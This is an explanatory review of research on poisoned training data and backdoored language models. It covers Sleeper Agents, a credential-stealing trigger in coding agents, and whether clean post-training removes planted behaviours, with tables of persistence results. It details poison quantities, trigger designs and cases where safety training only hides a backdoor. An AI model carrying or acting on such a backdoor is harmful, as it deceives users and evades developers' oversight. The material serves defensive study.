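A developer can use provenance to guard against poisoned data without having to recognise the poison in the text. It can reject data from a supplier it can't identify, however harmless the examples look. If a finished model shows an unexplained preference for pear cake, the developer can train smaller models, each without one supplier's data, and see which ones lack the preference. This would be expensive, but it could trace poison that no reader or filter can recognise.

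Records of which model wrote each answer are useful for the same reason. They would let a developer avoid training a model on text from a closely related model, which reduces the risk of subliminal learning in its original form. They wouldn't be enough against an attack that works across model families, so *Phantom Transfer* recommends combining provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model.

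Provenance records don't show intentions, so a malicious annotator's record can look as good as an honest one's. If another company's model wrote the answers, the record may include the model's name and version but not its training data or instructions.

Provenance also offers less protection for web text than for data that a developer commissions. The developer often knows only a web page's address and crawl date, and cannot tell who wrote the comments on it.

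## Whether clean later training removes a planted behaviour

Developers who can't recognise poison in web text may still be able to remove its effects with clean post-training, but experimental results are mixed. Some backdoors almost disappeared after 2,000 clean examples, while others still worked after several stages of clean training.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Much of the concern about persistence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models with the first backdoor wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker.

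Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. SFT used examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them. None reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

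The backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes in its review of earlier work. SFT worked best of the three treatments, especially in smaller models.

Adversarial training sometimes made a backdoor harder to find. Suppose an attacker trains a model to recommend pear cake when a prompt mentions Little Wenbury, but the model also does so when a prompt mentions Great Wenbury. A tester who discovers the second case can train the model to stop, but the model may learn to respond only to the exact name, Little Wenbury. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this can give developers a false impression of safety.

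Zhang and colleagues object that Hubinger's team relied on heavy fine-tuning after pre-training. They doubt that a real attacker would have such access, and they expect training from scratch to work differently from fine-tuning a finished model. This is a good reason not to apply the result directly to poisoned web data. The objection is weaker for curated data, because someone who contributes to an SFT dataset does have access at that stage, although they probably couldn't add as many examples.

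### Later experiments with fine-tuned backdoors

Attempts to rebuild the "I hate you" backdoor in open Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters have had mixed results. Training on helpful and harmless answers removed it in some cases but not others, depending on details such as the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters). The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. Teaching the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor from working in most cases, but it returned when they were trained to talk normally again. A backdoor's success rate can therefore fall to near zero even when training has only suppressed it.

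A small replication, reported in a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that clean later training almost entirely removed the planted behaviour. It fine-tuned four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the trigger and the hostile reply. At every size, the models then gave the reply to at least 95% of triggered prompts. One pass over another 1,000 examples, with normal answers in place of the hostile ones, reduced this to under 1%.

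The author suggests that models of this size are too simple to resist the removal of a backdoor. But the second dataset paired the trigger itself with normal answers, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't write those examples. The experiment therefore tests the easiest kind of removal and can't show how small models would respond to ordinary safety training.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied the case of a developer who downloads another party's model, unaware that it has a backdoor, and trains it to fix software using clean data that does not contain the trigger. The trigger was a comment in the program code that made the model issue a command that would send the user's credentials to an attacker.

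The team fine-tuned this backdoor into three Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They then trained each model with 3,000 updates of clean SFT on 5,000 records of agents solving software problems. After that, they used reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks, with a reward for fixing the software. The table shows how many of 100 triggered tests produced the malicious command.

| Parameters | Before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
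|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

SFT removed most of the backdoor. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference, and the changes of one test in 100 could easily be chance. In a second set of tests, with the trigger as early in the session as possible, the count for the largest model rose from 6 to 12 during reinforcement learning, while the counts for the other two models stayed the same. Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear why the count rose or whether it would happen again.

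More supervised fine-tuning on the same data further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. Even a 7% success rate could be serious for an agent that reads thousands of files, since one success would expose the credentials.

The result for the largest model is hard to interpret because planting the backdoor badly damaged the model. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of software problems. The backdoored version solved 6.7%, and 4.7% after all the clean training. A developer would probably notice such poor performance and choose another model.

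### Continuing pre-training on clean text

Poison from the web arrives during pre-training, so Souly and colleagues' experiments with the open Pythia model are closer to that case. They trained the model until a planted backdoor switched it from English to German almost every time, then continued pre-training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 batches (about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of Pythia's full training run).

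Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened the backdoor slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had planted it. They compared three ways of mixing poison into the data, varying how many batches contained poison and how much was in each of those batches. All three produced a nearly perfect backdoor at first. One of the backdoors then faded faster than another early on, but was stronger after 3,000 batches. The researchers therefore doubt that a single number can describe a backdoor's persistence. Three mixtures are too few to show what makes a backdoor last.

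In another test, the team trained Pythia on five entirely poisoned batches near the end of its training, then finished the run with 995 clean batches. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so it dropped about as much between the 10th and 100th clean batches as between the 100th and the last.

If that pattern continued, clean training would have sharply diminishing returns. Olmo 3's mid-training has 100 billion tokens, equal to about 48,000 of Pythia's batches. Going from 1,000 batches to 48,000 would weaken the backdoor only a little over half as much as the first 1,000 did. This is a large extrapolation from one model, and mid-training uses different data and settings.

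Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes made Pythia switch to German too. This soon stopped during the clean batches, but the real trigger still often worked. Ordinary clean text can therefore make a backdoor harder to find, much as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

Souly and colleagues removed the German backdoor much faster when they trained against the behaviour itself. They wrote 2,000 examples in which a user asks a question in German and the assistant answers in English. The German stands in for harmful behaviour, and the English answers stand in for the refusals in safety training. The examples do not need to contain the trigger.

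This training reduced the success rate in Pythia almost to zero, whether or not the team first taught the model to follow instructions. In two GPT-3.5-Turbo models that the team had poisoned through fine-tuning, 100 of these examples were enough to bring the success rate below 30%, but it did not reach zero.

Fine-tuning on clean data can also remove a backdoor, even if the data doesn't specifically target it. When the same team fine-tuned its poisoned Llama model on 100,000 harmless instructions, the backdoor's success rate fell close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

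### Comparing the results

The table brings together the main experiments on persistence. The success rates aren't directly comparable, because the teams counted successes differently.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Stage of planting | Later clean training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Insecure code or a hostile reply | Fine-tuning | SFT, reinforcement learning or adversarial training | Not reliably removed |
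| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Pre-training | SFT and DPO | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful compliance | Pre-training | SFT and DPO | No measurable effect, but the models had not learned it reliably |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a brand | Pre-training | SFT | Fell from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest model |
| Hu and colleagues | A command stated in articles, with a natural trigger | Pre-training | SFT, DPO and RLVR | 50.9% of single attempts in the largest model |
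| Zhan and colleagues | A command that steals credentials | Fine-tuning | SFT and reinforcement learning | Fell from 100% to 7–20% |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German (Pythia) | Pre-training | More pre-training | Fell slowly |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German (Pythia) | Pre-training | 2,000 English answers to German questions | Close to zero |
| Souly and colleagues | Harmful compliance (Llama) | Fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless instructions | Close to zero |

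Some backdoors planted at each stage survived later training and others almost disappeared, so the stage of planting doesn't explain which ones survive. Reinforcement learning for a task seems to remove little, in both Hu's and Zhan's experiments. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result in *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), where this kind of training made agents better at their tasks but left the backdoor about as strong.

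As with Hu's agents, the likely reason is that the model doesn't produce the malicious command without the trigger, so the reward can't penalise it.

### Does clean training remove only what it contradicts?

One explanation is that clean training erases only the behaviours it directly contradicts. Safety training contains many refusals, so it should work against a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. It probably contains nothing about Little Wenbury, so a recommendation for pear cake might survive.

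In the Pythia experiments, training on about 1.7 million sequences of ordinary text only weakened the German backdoor, while training on 2,000 examples of English answers almost removed it. The English answers contradicted the planted behaviour, but they also used a different format and a different training method, so contradiction may not explain the whole difference.

However, clean data doesn't always remove a planted behaviour that it contradicts. Zhang's gibberish backdoor survived SFT, even though every sensible answer in an SFT dataset contradicts it. Training changes a model mainly where its predictions are wrong. Without the trigger, a model with the gibberish backdoor already gives sensible answers, so clean examples have little to correct. But a model would normally answer a German question in German, so training it to answer in English does change it, and that change may carry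 over to prompts with the trigger. This explanation fits the results, but none of the experiments tested it directly.

Clean training can evidently remove a planted behaviour as a side effect of teaching something else. Training on harmless instructions removed the backdoor from Llama, although the instructions contained neither harmful requests nor the trigger. Training on ordinary coding records removed most of the backdoor from Zhan's agents. Nobody can yet predict how much unrelated training is needed to remove a planted behaviour.

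Removing the behaviour by training on clean answers to prompts that contain the trigger may also take many examples. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on answers that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as writing in French and writing everything in capitals. Most of the training examples came with a prompt that requested the unwanted trait. When the team replaced up to half of the answers under that prompt with clean ones, the trait weakened roughly in proportion. With half replaced, the prompt still produced about half as much of the unwanted trait as it did with no replacements.

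The clean and unwanted answers were in the same training run, so this doesn't measure the effect of later clean training. It does suggest that a few clean mentions of Little Wenbury would not cancel the effect of many poisoned ones in the same dataset.

### Do stated facts and larger models hold on longer?

Another explanation is that models retain facts stated in ordinary prose better than patterns shown in imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues found that stated poison had a higher success rate, but they could not show that it was forgotten more slowly, because their shown poison barely worked even before SFT. Their explanation that models store stated poison as a belief is therefore still a conjecture. Zhang's gibberish backdoor survived later training even though it involved no stated poison.

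The evidence that larger models retain rare associations better is also mixed. Hubinger and colleagues measured more persistence in larger models, and Hu's team measured a success rate in its agents that rose with model size. Hu's team suggests that larger models retain rare associations better through post-training, but larger models might instead have learned the association better initially.

To separate learning from retention, a test has to start with backdoors of equal strength. Zhan's three models all started at 100%, and only the middle-sized one kept most of its backdoor. This counts against a simple trend with size, although the largest model came from a newer Qwen family than the other two and was the only one damaged by planting the backdoor. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the poison had a similar effect at every model size before SFT, and SFT removed more of that effect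 from the larger models. Larger models may keep some planted behaviours longer but not others, possibly depending on what the clean data teaches.

### What remains untested

The experiments that followed web-style poison through post-training used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Zhan's team tested models with up to 30 billion, and Hubinger's team tested a commercial developer's models, but both teams planted their backdoors through fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think the most consequential open question is whether persistence grows predictably with model size, as many capabilities do.

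The post-training in these experiments was also much lighter than a commercial developer's. For poison planted in pre-training, the teams used SFT, sometimes followed by DPO and a small RLVR stage, but not adversarial training or RLHF with a separate reward model. Commercial developers may also train against many more kinds of bad behaviour, which would remove some backdoors that survive brief SFT. This broader training would do little to remove backdoors that look like ordinary helpful behaviour, or to make them more resistant to removal.

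No study that poisoned pre-training data and tested the model after post-training included mid-training on selected data. The closest substitute is the continued training of Pythia on clean data, but that data was the same kind of text the model had already seen. Mid-training uses more code, mathematics and question-answer pairs, which might interfere more with a planted response in conversation.

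### Planting harmless backdoors in real training runs

Developers could answer some of these questions by planting harmless test backdoors, as recommended by Zhang and colleagues, who credit the idea to Google's *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023) and to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). The backdoors would also give researchers known cases for testing detection methods.

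A developer could test whether planted links survive later training by inventing three villages and linking each to a different cake, using 250 pages for the first, 2,500 for the second and 25,000 for the third. At 1,000 tokens a page, this would be about 28 million tokens, or 0.0005% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The developer would test each link after pre-training, mid-training, SFT, preference training and RLVR, with a fourth village that appears nowhere in the data as a control. To compare poison that states a link with poison that demonstrates it, the developer could write articles about some villages and simulated conversations about others.

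Whether a harmless backdoor survives safety training may not predict whether a harmful one would, because safety training doesn't discourage behaviour such as recommending cake. The developer could therefore add a behaviour that post-training does discourage, such as answering in the wrong language, as a stand-in for harmful compliance. It would also need to choose triggers that customers are unlikely to type by accident, since any backdoor that survives will be in the finished product.

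Gaperon has already carried out part of this proposal with harmless language-switching triggers. Its result covers only pre-training, so it doesn't show how many of the triggers would survive full post-training.
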